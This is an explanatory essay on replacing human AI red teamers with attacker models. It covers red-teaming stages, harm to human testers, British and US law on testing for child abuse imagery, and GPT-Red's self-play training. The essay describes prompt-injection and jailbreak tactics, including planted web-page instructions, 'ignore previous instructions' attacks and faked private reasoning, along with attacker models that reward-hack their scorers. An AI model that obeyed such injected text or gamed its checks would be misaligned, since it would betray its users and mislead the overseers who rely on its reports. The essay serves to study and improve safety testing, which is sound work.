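# Trade-offs in replacing human red teamers with automated attacker models

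## What human red teamers do and which parts a model can take over

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find failures that its makers can then fix. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers later took it from them and narrowed its meaning. After the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a think tank at Georgetown University, observed that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a language model by writing prompts to it. Breaking into the software around the model counted as a separate kind of test.

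Red teaming has no settled definition. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, adopts the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes it as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Unlike an ordinary user, a red teamer wants the model to misbehave. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which behaviours to test for or who, besides the developers, should do the testing. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and a large body of research, and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counts as success. The claim that a model can "do red teaming" is therefore too vague unless it specifies which part of the work the model does.

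Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that explains how to write essays, and has trained it to refuse to write the essay itself. The chatbot is the *target model*, the model under attack. A *jailbreak* is an input from the user that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a red teamer might get a finished essay from the chatbot by asking for a speech in a school play. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that overrides those the model should obey, and it often sits in an email, file or web page that the model reads. For example, a web page on the French Revolution might contain a line telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend one publisher's textbook. A pupil who asks for a summary of the page is not the attacker and may never see the line.

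An *attacker model* is an AI model prompted or trained to produce such attacks. The *scorer* decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a teacher reading the reply, a program that counts sentences of finished essay, or another model. A *scenario* is a fixed test situation with a stated goal for the attacker, such as "obtain 300 words of usable essay by chatting", and a rule for success. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack succeeds. These two rates can differ greatly, since an attacker that needs fifty tries to get one essay in each scenario succeeds in 2% of its attempts and 100% of its scenarios. A *failure type* is a class of failures with a common cause or harm. "Writes the essay when the request looks like fiction" is one failure type, however many prompts trigger it.

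### From crowd workers to attacker models

Automated and manual red teaming both took on a recognisable form in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions, a DeepMind chatbot answer them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) score the answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). The researchers offered the method as a complement to manual testing. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowd workers in the United States make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, each a short conversation. The researchers called this approach expensive and possibly slow, and planned to compare it with automation.

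Attacker models have developed considerably since then. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes one that was rewarded for attacks that both succeeded and differed from its earlier ones. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its internal automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injections against the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which led to a security update. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the phase that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

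### Who the human red teamers are

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, distinguish four kinds of human red teamer by their pay, expertise and ties to the organiser. Experts, such as security analysts or physicians, are employees or contractors who handle the high-stakes evaluations. Outsourced contractors work through business-process firms, are paid by the hour or task, and usually follow structured guidelines. Crowd workers pick up single tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and often start with little expertise. Volunteers are unpaid and take part out of interest or because the system affects them. The public challenge at DEF CON in 2023 drew on volunteers.

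It is not always clear who counts as a red teamer. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offers $300,000 in its latest public contest for ways to jailbreak AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), so entrants are unpaid unless they win. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Some people do the work without the job title. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or near red teaming in China, includes engineers who attack models as one task among others and product managers who are responsible for the results.

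What red teamers find depends on who they are. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much better at attacking the model than others, and some reused the same template repeatedly because pay per task rewards speed. Feffer and colleagues found that, across exercises, crowds with limited time chose risks where success was easy, while experts usually had more time and sometimes had a version of the model without its safeguards. A result showing that a model outperforms human red teamers therefore means something quite different if the humans were hurried workers paid per task than if they were specialists with weeks to work.

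### Five stages of the work

A red-teaming exercise has five stages: choosing which risks to test, writing attacks, running them, judging the results, and reporting problems so that they get fixed.

People have to choose what to test for before anyone writes a prompt. In the homework example, somebody has to decide that the problem is finished essays, rather than wrong dates or a colder tone towards pupils who spell badly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a threat model, a worked-out account of what could go wrong, and pairs each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Company staff set the first priorities because they know the model best, and outside experts then broaden or refine them. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and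 power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 leaned towards misleading pictures and bias. CSET concluded that a framework for automating prompts cannot decide which flaws to test for. But models do help with the details. After people had picked illicit advice as a category, OpenAI had a model brainstorm specific kinds for its attacker model to pursue.

Most people think of red teaming as writing attacks. The red teamer on the homework helper tries the school play pretext, then asks for a "sample answer", then claims to be a teacher preparing a lesson. Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers an open-ended version of this task, asking them to be creative and keep each conversation to one topic. In the mixed approach that Ahmad and colleagues describe, people write an initial set of prompts and a model uses them to generate a much larger set. In the fully automated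 approach, the attacker model writes all the prompts and may revise each attempt after seeing the reply.

Running the attacks takes patience because a language model's replies vary at random. The school-play request might fail nine times and work on the tenth. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers required participants to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, and everyone sent their prompts through Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Ganguli and colleagues took a simpler approach, showing workers two replies at every turn and asking them to pick the more harmful one, which gave each worker twice as many chances to catch a failure. Of the five stages, this one needs the least judgement.

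It can be hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether a homework helper that supplies a thesis, five topic sentences and a conclusion has written the essay. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how far the attack had succeeded in each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised the success-or-failure figure to 0.55. Some replies also needed specialist knowledge to assess, and the researchers could not tell whether a given worker knew enough chemistry to judge if a dangerous recipe would work.

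An automated scorer has the same difficulty, since somebody has to give it a standard, and people only partly agree on that standard. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can flag harmless replies, which people then spend time checking, or miss harmful ones, which can hide a whole type of failure. Researchers have mostly studied people as writers of attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists seventeen manual red-teaming works in which participants wrote prompts and four in which they evaluated outputs.

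Red teamers report their findings so that developers can fix the problems. OpenAI asks its outside red teamers to record the prompt and reply, the category and severity of the harm, and how they judged the severity. Staff then decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Human testers of GPT-4o's speech abilities found that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice, and OpenAI used those recordings to build a safeguard and a repeatable test. The makers of the homework helper would do something similar on a small scale, training it on requests that look like fiction and keeping a few hundred variants to test the next version. Part of this stage can also be automated, as when GPT-Red's attacks feed directly into the training of OpenAI's production models.

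The table sets out who does what under each arrangement. "Assisted" corresponds to what Ahmad and colleagues call mixed methods.

| Stage | Manual | Assisted | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to worry about | Staff and outside experts | People choose the areas, a model suggests examples | People set the scenarios and the rule for success, a model may fill in specific goals |
| Writing attacks | Red teamer | Red teamer writes the first prompts, a model produces variants | Attacker model |
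| Running them | Red teamer, by hand | Program repeats each prompt | Program |
| Judging the results | Red teamer or separate reviewers | Classifier picks out candidates, a person decides | Classifier or another model |
| Reporting and fixing | Red teamer documents, staff decide on the fix | People report, a model turns findings into repeatable tests | Attacks go into training, staff decide on policy |

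Replacing human red teamers generally means that a model writes the attacks, a program runs them and a model judges them, while people supervise by choosing the scenarios and making policy decisions. Even GPT-Red fits this description, because OpenAI built its scenarios and specified what the attacker controls and what counts as success. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST, the US standards institute, lists red teaming by the general public, by experts, by the two combined, and by AI together with human teams, but not by AI alone.

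### Why automate, and what might go missing

Zhang and colleagues find three arguments in the literature for automating red teaming, one of which is cost and speed. At the rates Ganguli and colleagues paid, a crowd worker's conversation cost between $1.50 and $1.90, so half a million of them would have cost at least $750,000. The comparison with the half-million questions of Perez and colleagues is rough, since a question takes less work than a conversation, but the cost gap widens as models get cheaper to run.

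Scale is a separate argument from cost, because spending more on human red teamers may not produce enough attacks. In arguing for GPT-Red, OpenAI says that human exercises take too long to design and run, and cannot supply the volume and variety of examples a developer needs to train a model to resist attacks. The remaining argument is that automation could reduce psychological harm to red teamers, who have to think like adversaries and read what the target model produces. Ahmad and colleagues list this harm among the limitations of red teaming.

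But replacing human red teamers could bring two losses. One is that an attacker model might miss failure types that a person would have found. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work, and NIST acknowledges in its guidance that people and AI may be suited to eliciting different harms. If the homework helper's makers rely on a model that has learned to present requests as fiction, they may never discover that a pupil can get a whole essay by asking for help with one sentence at a time.

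The other fear is deskilling, in which the remaining red teamers lose skill because a machine has taken over the tasks that kept them in practice. Zhang and colleagues, who draw on the history of content moderation, worry that automation could take away red teamers' ability to oversee the work meaningfully. Ahmad and colleagues add that more capable models demand more knowledge from whoever judges their outputs. Supervisors would then need more skill while getting less practice, and they would be expected to notice any failure type that the attacker model had missed.

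## How the work harms people and how much automation spares them

An attacker model can spare people only the parts of red teaming that it takes over, so the health argument for automation depends on which parts hurt them. A red teamer testing whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, for example, might start by learning how racists talk. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studied people who moderate online content, label data or red team AI systems. One participant described reading white supremacist blogs to absorb the language and then going over it with the team.

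Next she plays the part, inventing requests that a racist might make and rewording them until one works. She reads the reply, records it with a note of how harmful it is, and starts again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work "interactional labor". Unlike a content moderator, who sees disturbing material that other people have posted, a red teamer helps to make it. She may not be able to talk about any of this at home, since red teamers often sign non-disclosure agreements covering the weaknesses they find.

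Writing and reading can harm people in different ways. *Moral injury* is the guilt and shame that come from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. In red teaming it comes largely from playing the role and writing the requests, and the *AURA* interviews suggest that being better at this could make people feel worse about themselves. *Secondary trauma* means symptoms such as intrusive thoughts and persistent sadness in someone who has only seen or heard about another person's suffering, and reading alone can cause it. *Desensitisation* is the fading of emotional reactions after repeated exposure. It makes the work more bearable, but one content worker worried that it could cloud judgement, which would be a problem for anyone who rates how harmful replies are.

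Writing attack prompts can hurt the writer even when the target model behaves well. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked students and graduates of regional Korean universities, who face prejudice in hiring and marriage, to make chatbots express that prejudice. One man whose attacks failed still felt ashamed, because he had kept drawing on his own experiences to get the model to agree that he was inferior. By contrast, a red teamer in the *AURA* interviews sent prompts from a prepared list and then evaluated the replies, and found it reassuring to be able to think "okay, I didn't come up with this."

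Red teaming may harm people even though they know that no person receives the abuse. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress despite knowing that she was not real, though the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. This is fairly close to red teaming, but the experiment measured stress during a session, not lasting harm. The paper also draws a much more distant comparison with soldiers who had killed in war, who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others with similar exposure to violence.

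### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how common lasting psychological harm is among working AI red teamers. The available evidence consists of analogies, some interviews, one small before-and-after study and several surveys of content moderators.

The analogies come from Pendse and colleagues, who collected no new data. They compared playing a malicious role with acting, anticipating harms with therapy, documenting harms with war photography, and the repetitiveness of the work with content moderation. In the case of acting, people who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to show similar symptoms in daily life. Such comparisons are a sensible way to work out what might go wrong and what might help, but they can't establish how many red teamers suffer or how badly.

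*AURA* reports a mid-2023 survey of 67 content workers, including nine red teamers, and interviews with 22, including seven red teamers. The researchers recruited participants through technology companies and personal referrals, so the sample may not be typical. Workers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a new wariness in daily life, and one spoke of "scarring [their] brain for money". On average, though, workers rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40.

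The researchers then presented their conclusions at workshops with 14 content workers. Moral injury was among the three challenges that drew the least agreement, although only one participant described themselves as an AI tester. The interviews for *Organization Matters* also covered emotional reactions to harmful content, but so few interviews can't establish a rate of harm either.

Older data suggest less harm. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues measured their crowd workers' wellbeing in several ways, and the workers felt positive about the tasks, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. But crowd workers who dislike a task can stop accepting it, and a small minority did most of the attacking, so the answers may mostly reflect people who could tolerate the work.

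Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring harm from red teaming directly. Their 20 participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after a 45-minute session. Distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by the usual conventions. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount, while self-esteem and positive emotions stayed about the same. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One asked to stop early, yet 14 said the session was too short.

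Other red teamers might have milder reactions, since these participants were attacking their own identity, which most red teamers don't do all day. But reactions could also be worse, since the researchers had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, and a single session is weak evidence about the effects of months of work. The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the distress came from red teaming rather than from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination.

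The best measurements of harm come from content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The average score was 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population. Earlier work by the same research group found 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range, but it used an anonymous online sample, and distressed moderators may have been more likely to reply. Pendse and colleagues attribute a far higher figure, 93.1%, to a survey by Spence's group. That figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier results Spence and DeMarco report, so the lower figures are safer to use.

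In the 2025 survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This second group scored almost the same as moderators who saw it less often. The survey measured moderators only once, so it can't show that exposure caused the distress. Other features of the job clearly affect wellbeing too, since half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

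Moderators often spend more hours than red teamers reading harmful material, but they don't write it. These figures may therefore overstate the harm red teamers suffer from reading and leave out any harm from writing.

### What automation removes

An attacker model takes over most of the role-playing and writing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* notes that instructions for attacker models typically begin by giving the model a role, while instructions for people more often begin with an objective. In that paper's simulations, an attacker model wrote 4,500 attack prompts from 45 sets of instructions. Somebody still had to name the harms, but didn't have to think up many ways to ask for each one.

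Reading is harder to get rid of, because the scorer makes mistakes and somebody has to check it. Suppose ten people each write 40 attacks a day and read every reply. The company then brings in an attacker model whose attacks produce 2,000 replies a day that the scorer marks as harmful. How much people read now depends on how many of those replies the company audits.

| Arrangement | Attacks written by people per day | Items read by people per day | Items per person, if ten share the reading |
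|---|---|---|---|
| Ten human red teamers | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| Attacker model, 5% of flagged successes audited | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Attacker model, all flagged successes audited | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |

On these numbers, automation reduces reading as long as people audit less than a fifth of the flagged successes. But many of the 400 replies that the human red teamers read would be refusals, whereas almost everything in the audit is harmful if the scorer works. If a quarter of the human attacks succeeded, the ten people would read 100 harmful replies a day between them, the same number as in the 5% audit. If the attacks succeeded as often as in the Korean study, whose participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, the ten people would read about 250, and automation would reduce harmful reading only if the audit covered less than about 13% of the flagged successes.

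A company would also want a person to look at the most serious successes before deciding whether to release the model, so the 5% it audits would probably be worse than average.

Staffing could matter even more than the size of the audit. The company might well automate to save money and keep only one red teamer out of ten. With a quarter of human attacks succeeding, each red teamer used to read ten harmful replies a day. The one who remains now reads 100 a day. The total hasn't changed, but one person reads all of it, and Spence and DeMarco linked daily exposure with greater distress. The other nine are spared the reading, but they have lost their jobs and their say in the work.

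Automation removes nearly all the writing of attacks and an uncertain amount of the reading. The evidence that reading causes harm is much better than the evidence that writing does, which consists mostly of interviews and analogies. Automation would still be a real help to red teamers whose main trouble is guilt, but it might do little for those who can't forget what they have read.

In content moderation, platforms already use AI to filter posts, but Spence and DeMarco consider the benefit limited because moderators still have to review flagged material by hand. Pendse and colleagues fear that automating red teaming will leave people with the content that automated methods don't cover well, which could be more extreme than what they see now. Nobody has tested this prediction. Some workers in the *AURA* interviews welcomed automated tools because they hoped to see less harmful content.

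### Child sexual abuse material

The law limits what anyone may produce or hold when testing a model for child sexual abuse material, even if a machine does the testing. These limits restrict automation in an area that would otherwise be an obvious candidate for it, since few people would want to write the requests or look at the results.

British law on child abuse material covers photographs, realistic computer-made images and some images that don't look real. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such material even when testing a model's safety. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove these images from the internet, points out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could also commit an offence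 by producing an image accidentally.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers anything, including a program or an online service, that is made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or "facilitating" their creation. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing. In August the official online text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force.

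The Act also includes a "Technology Testing Defence", under which a minister can permit organisations to possess image generators to find out what the models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The expected testers are AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government also planned a group of experts whose work would include supporting the testers' wellbeing. Developers don't get permission automatically, so a company that starts testing without it takes a legal risk.

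In the United States, federal law bans producing or possessing sexual images of real children, including software-altered images of identifiable children. A narrow defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but a testing programme could not rely on it. When Britain announced its testing defence in November 2025, US federal law had no equivalent for AI developers.

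US law on wholly synthetic images is more complicated. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual images that involve no real child, though producing and distributing obscene ones can still be a crime. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them stand. The dismissal therefore offers little reassurance to a company that generates images to test a product. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that a US ruling on such images would fail in Britain. A company that tests in both countries would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

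Attacker models could make the legal problem worse. If a program gets past an image generator's safeguards overnight, the company may end up with hundreds of illegal files, and anyone who opens them to check the scorer is viewing illegal images. An attacker model trained to extract such images might count as something made for "facilitating" their creation under the British offence, although no court has considered the question. Without authorisation, a developer can't safely find out what its model would produce if the refusals failed.

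### Protections that keep people in the work

Employers can protect red teamers without automating all the attacks. Limiting exposure has the best support, because it follows from the moderator surveys. If daily exposure causes the damage, giving people whole days away from harmful material should help more than trimming an hour from every shift. In the example above, ten people could take turns, each reading the 100 flagged replies once a fortnight. The *AURA* survey also found that people who spent more hours on harmful content, in total or without a break, tended to sleep worse. These findings are correlations, and nobody has yet tried such a rota on red teamers and measured the result. Many employers of content workers also encourage longer exposure. Workers told Zhang and colleagues that managers judged their productivity by hours worked or volume reviewed, which made them feel pressure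 to work longer.

The evidence for counselling and other wellbeing services is mixed. Moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress, though 60.6% of the sample said the services made them feel heard or valued. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. Distress might cause that worry rather than result from it, but employers can easily keep counsellors separate from management and tell staff they have done so. Access is another problem. Only five of the nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey had used professional support, and one interviewee said wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning contract staff.

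Peer support looks more promising. In an earlier moderator study that Pendse and colleagues cite, people who talked to colleagues had lower distress. This too is a correlation, and less distressed people may talk more. Secrecy may not prevent such conversations, because a non-disclosure agreement that covers a newly found weakness may not cover how the red teamer felt while finding it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers from different companies could meet to discuss those feelings, perhaps through a professional body like the actors' unions.

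Software can soften harmful content by blurring images, showing them in grey, hiding faces or muting sound. Workers who spent longer stretches on such content rated blurring and face-blocking as more useful. But these ratings reflect workers' preferences and don't establish that the tools protect them. One worker preferred unfiltered images because the context mattered for the decision. The tools do nothing for text, which eight of the nine red teamers handled.

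Theatre has customs for leaving a role after a performance. Actors might think of the character as a separate person, or meet with the cast to discuss how playing the parts felt. Red teamers could use a separate login and alias for attacks, then log out and talk with colleagues when the session ends. These customs address the blurring of self and role, a harm from writing attacks that exposure limits for readers would miss. The support for them comes from theatre practitioners, and no trial has tested them on red teamers. Kim and colleagues offered a breathing exercise and a debriefing but took their last measurements beforehand, so their results can't show whether either one helped.

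A prepared list of prompts, a mild form of automation, is also meant to reduce the harm from writing attacks. Colleagues or a model can write the list, and the red teamer runs it, follows up on anything interesting and judges the replies. The only evidence so far that this eases guilt is one person's remark in an interview. An easy test would be to have some red teamers write their own attacks and others work from a list, then compare their distress.

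## How attacker models search for failures and what they overlook

An attacker model finds failures by trial and error, and the scorer's grade for each attack influences what the model writes next. OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly to find prompt injections, and its paper describes the training in enough detail to show which failures the search can reach.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red learns by *reinforcement learning*, which runs a model many times, scores what it does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The target model, which researchers call the defender, learns at the same time. They call this arrangement *self-play*.

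Each round, the training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models. The defender might be an assistant whose user wants it to search some emails and find a meeting time. The program then chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the assistant to send a private file to a stranger. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original email. It may change one tool response (the text that comes back when the defender opens an email or runs a search) or a few minor files, but nothing privileged, such as the user's standing instructions to the assistant.

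GPT-Red then sends a draft to the defender, sees some or all of what the defender did, and revises the draft. It can also write code that tries many variants at once. Only the final version counts towards the reward. In a separate experiment with an attacker model that had no such training, OpenAI found that revising an attack after each reply worked better than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

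Next, a mix of programs and language models checks that the attack is valid, meaning that it changes only what a real attacker could have changed. If it is, the training program puts the attack into the email and the defender continues from there. Finally, the program scores the outcome and updates both models.

OpenAI describes the rewards in words. For a prompt injection, the attacker's reward amounts to

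*R*(attacker) = *V* × *S*

where *V* is 1 if the attack is valid and 0 if not, and *S* is 1 if the attack achieves its goal and 0 if not. A brilliant attack that breaks the rules therefore earns nothing. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task, so for a valid attack its reward is roughly

*R*(defender) = (1 − *S*) × *T*

where *T* is 1 if the defender completes the task. If the assistant sends the file, GPT-Red gets 1 and the defender gets 0. If the assistant ignores the injected instruction and finds a meeting time, the rewards are reversed. If it refuses to open any emails, both get 0. Without *T*, a defender could earn full marks by refusing to work.

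In jailbreak scenarios, *S* is a graded score of how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, and the defender's objective is to keep it low.

GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate as the defenders improved. Early in training, the attacks just instructed the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later attacks imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender treated the imitation as its own. In smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another.

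### Prompted attackers and evolutionary search

A prompted attacker is much cheaper because it needs no training. An operator tells an ordinary language model what to attack and may also give it tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a commercial agent that assembles attacks from a library of more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. The operator only has to state the goal in plain language. Such an agent can combine known methods in a huge number of ways, but the library limits what it is likely to try.

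Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks and improves it over many generations. In the version Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built for *The Attacker Moves Second*, a language model receives a selection of past attacks with their results and writes eight new ones at a time. Another model grades each new attack from 1 to 10, which lets the search distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, as a plain pass or fail would not. The program sorts attacks into cells by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each cell, so a promising but unusual attack can survive even when a more ordinary one scores higher.

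Training seems to help most on hard targets. OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary prompted GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in the same ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than human red teamers did.

### Goals and rules that people set

GPT-Red searches for failures defined in advance. If its goal is to make an assistant send a private file to a stranger, and the assistant instead writes something insulting to the user's manager, the attack gets no reward. Training will tend to make that attack less common, even though a human red teamer would probably have recorded the insult.

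The limits on what GPT-Red may edit also keep it from finding some attacks. It changes a single tool response or set of files, so it doesn't train on attacks that combine an email and a calendar entry that each look innocent. In the jailbreak scenarios, the validity check rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This stops the attacker model from earning reward with gibberish, but it also excludes implausible attacks that a real attacker could use.

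One remedy is to build many more scenarios. OpenAI does this by converting ordinary tasks from its models' training, such as browsing, coding and handling email, so the range of attack scenarios grows with the range of work the models do. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to invent goals for prompt injections, each with its own question for the scorer. For the goal of persuading the user to exercise, for instance, the question was whether the reply urged daily exercise. This easily produced thousands of training examples, but people still chose the broad kinds of goal, such as making the target include a link or answer in a particular style.

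GPT-Red can attack unfamiliar systems once it has a goal. OpenAI tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, telling it to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. But staff had written the objectives, so the exercise didn't test whether GPT-Red could find a flaw it hadn't been told to look for, such as the agent revealing what other customers had bought. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

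### Scorers and reward hacking

Even if the goal is sensible, a flawed scorer can lead to *reward hacking*, where the attacker model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model not to follow instructions in the data it reads. The attacker model was supposed to make the defended model produce a target phrase, and it was scored on how likely that was. But it could write both the phrase and the text around it, so it learned to repeat one string over and over, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but provided no meaningful evidence about whether StruQ worked.

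OpenAI found a similar problem in its own training. In one scenario, the system instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted this as a violation. OpenAI describes such "edge case" attacks as common. They can reveal an instruction that needs rewriting, but they don't show that the defender obeyed an attacker against its user's wishes.

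Scorers make mistakes even when nothing is exploiting them. Suppose an attacker model writes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 succeed. The scorer flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 failures, or 198 false alarms. Only 31% of the 288 flagged attacks succeeded. If the false alarms have a common cause, training will teach the attacker model to produce more of them.

The ten missed successes may do more damage. Each receives a reward of zero, so training pushes the attacker model away from whatever produced it. A flawed scorer therefore hides a failure type from the results and also makes the attacker model less likely to find it again.

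Many developers use a language model as the scorer because it can judge outcomes that a simple program can't easily check, such as whether an assistant gave dangerous advice, as opposed to whether it sent a file. But a model judge has its own weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues point out that safety classifiers are machine learning models too, so an attacker can fool them much as it fools the target.

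Model judges also tend to favour their own text. This bias concerns writing quality rather than harmfulness, so it is only indirect evidence about red teaming, but it is still a reason to be wary of letting a model grade itself. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 as both the target and the scorer to train several attacker models at Microsoft, although they measured the final success rates with a separate classifier.

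People can catch scoring errors by checking the results. Nasr and colleagues examined all their attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scorer. They also ran a human red-teaming contest in which human judges ruled on appeals, because the automatic scoring was sometimes wrong. When OpenAI's staff replayed old human attacks against GPT-5.6, they found that the only recorded success was a scoring error. More specific scoring questions may also help, although Beutel and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that they did.

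Checking the attacks flagged as successes removes false alarms but doesn't find the successes the scorer missed. In the example above, the scorer leaves 9,712 attacks unflagged, of which ten are real successes. Someone who read 100 of the unflagged attacks at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding a real success.

### Mode collapse

An attacker model can also overlook failures that the scorer would have recognised, because it has found something that works better. Suppose it knows two tactics. Tactic A succeeds 60% of the time and tactic B succeeds 40% of the time. If the attacker model uses A with probability *p*, its expected success rate is

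0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

which is highest when *p* = 1. An attacker model that only maximises reward should therefore use A every time and never use B, although B works on two attempts in five. This narrowing onto a few tactics that earn reward is called *mode collapse*.

A common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading attempts across tactics. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the tactics, and is largest when the attacker model uses them all equally. If the attacker model maximises its expected success plus 0.2 times the entropy, the best probability for each tactic is proportional to exp(*r*/0.2), where *r* is the tactic's success rate. This is exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20.1, for A and exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, for B. The attacker model then uses A for 73% of its attempts and B for 27%, and its overall success rate falls from 60% to about 55%.

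The bonus helps less with rare failures. If a third tactic worked 5% of the time, it would get about 45 of every 1,000 attempts. Roughly two of those 45 would succeed, and a busy reviewer could easily miss them. The bonus also can't help with a tactic that the attacker model never tries.

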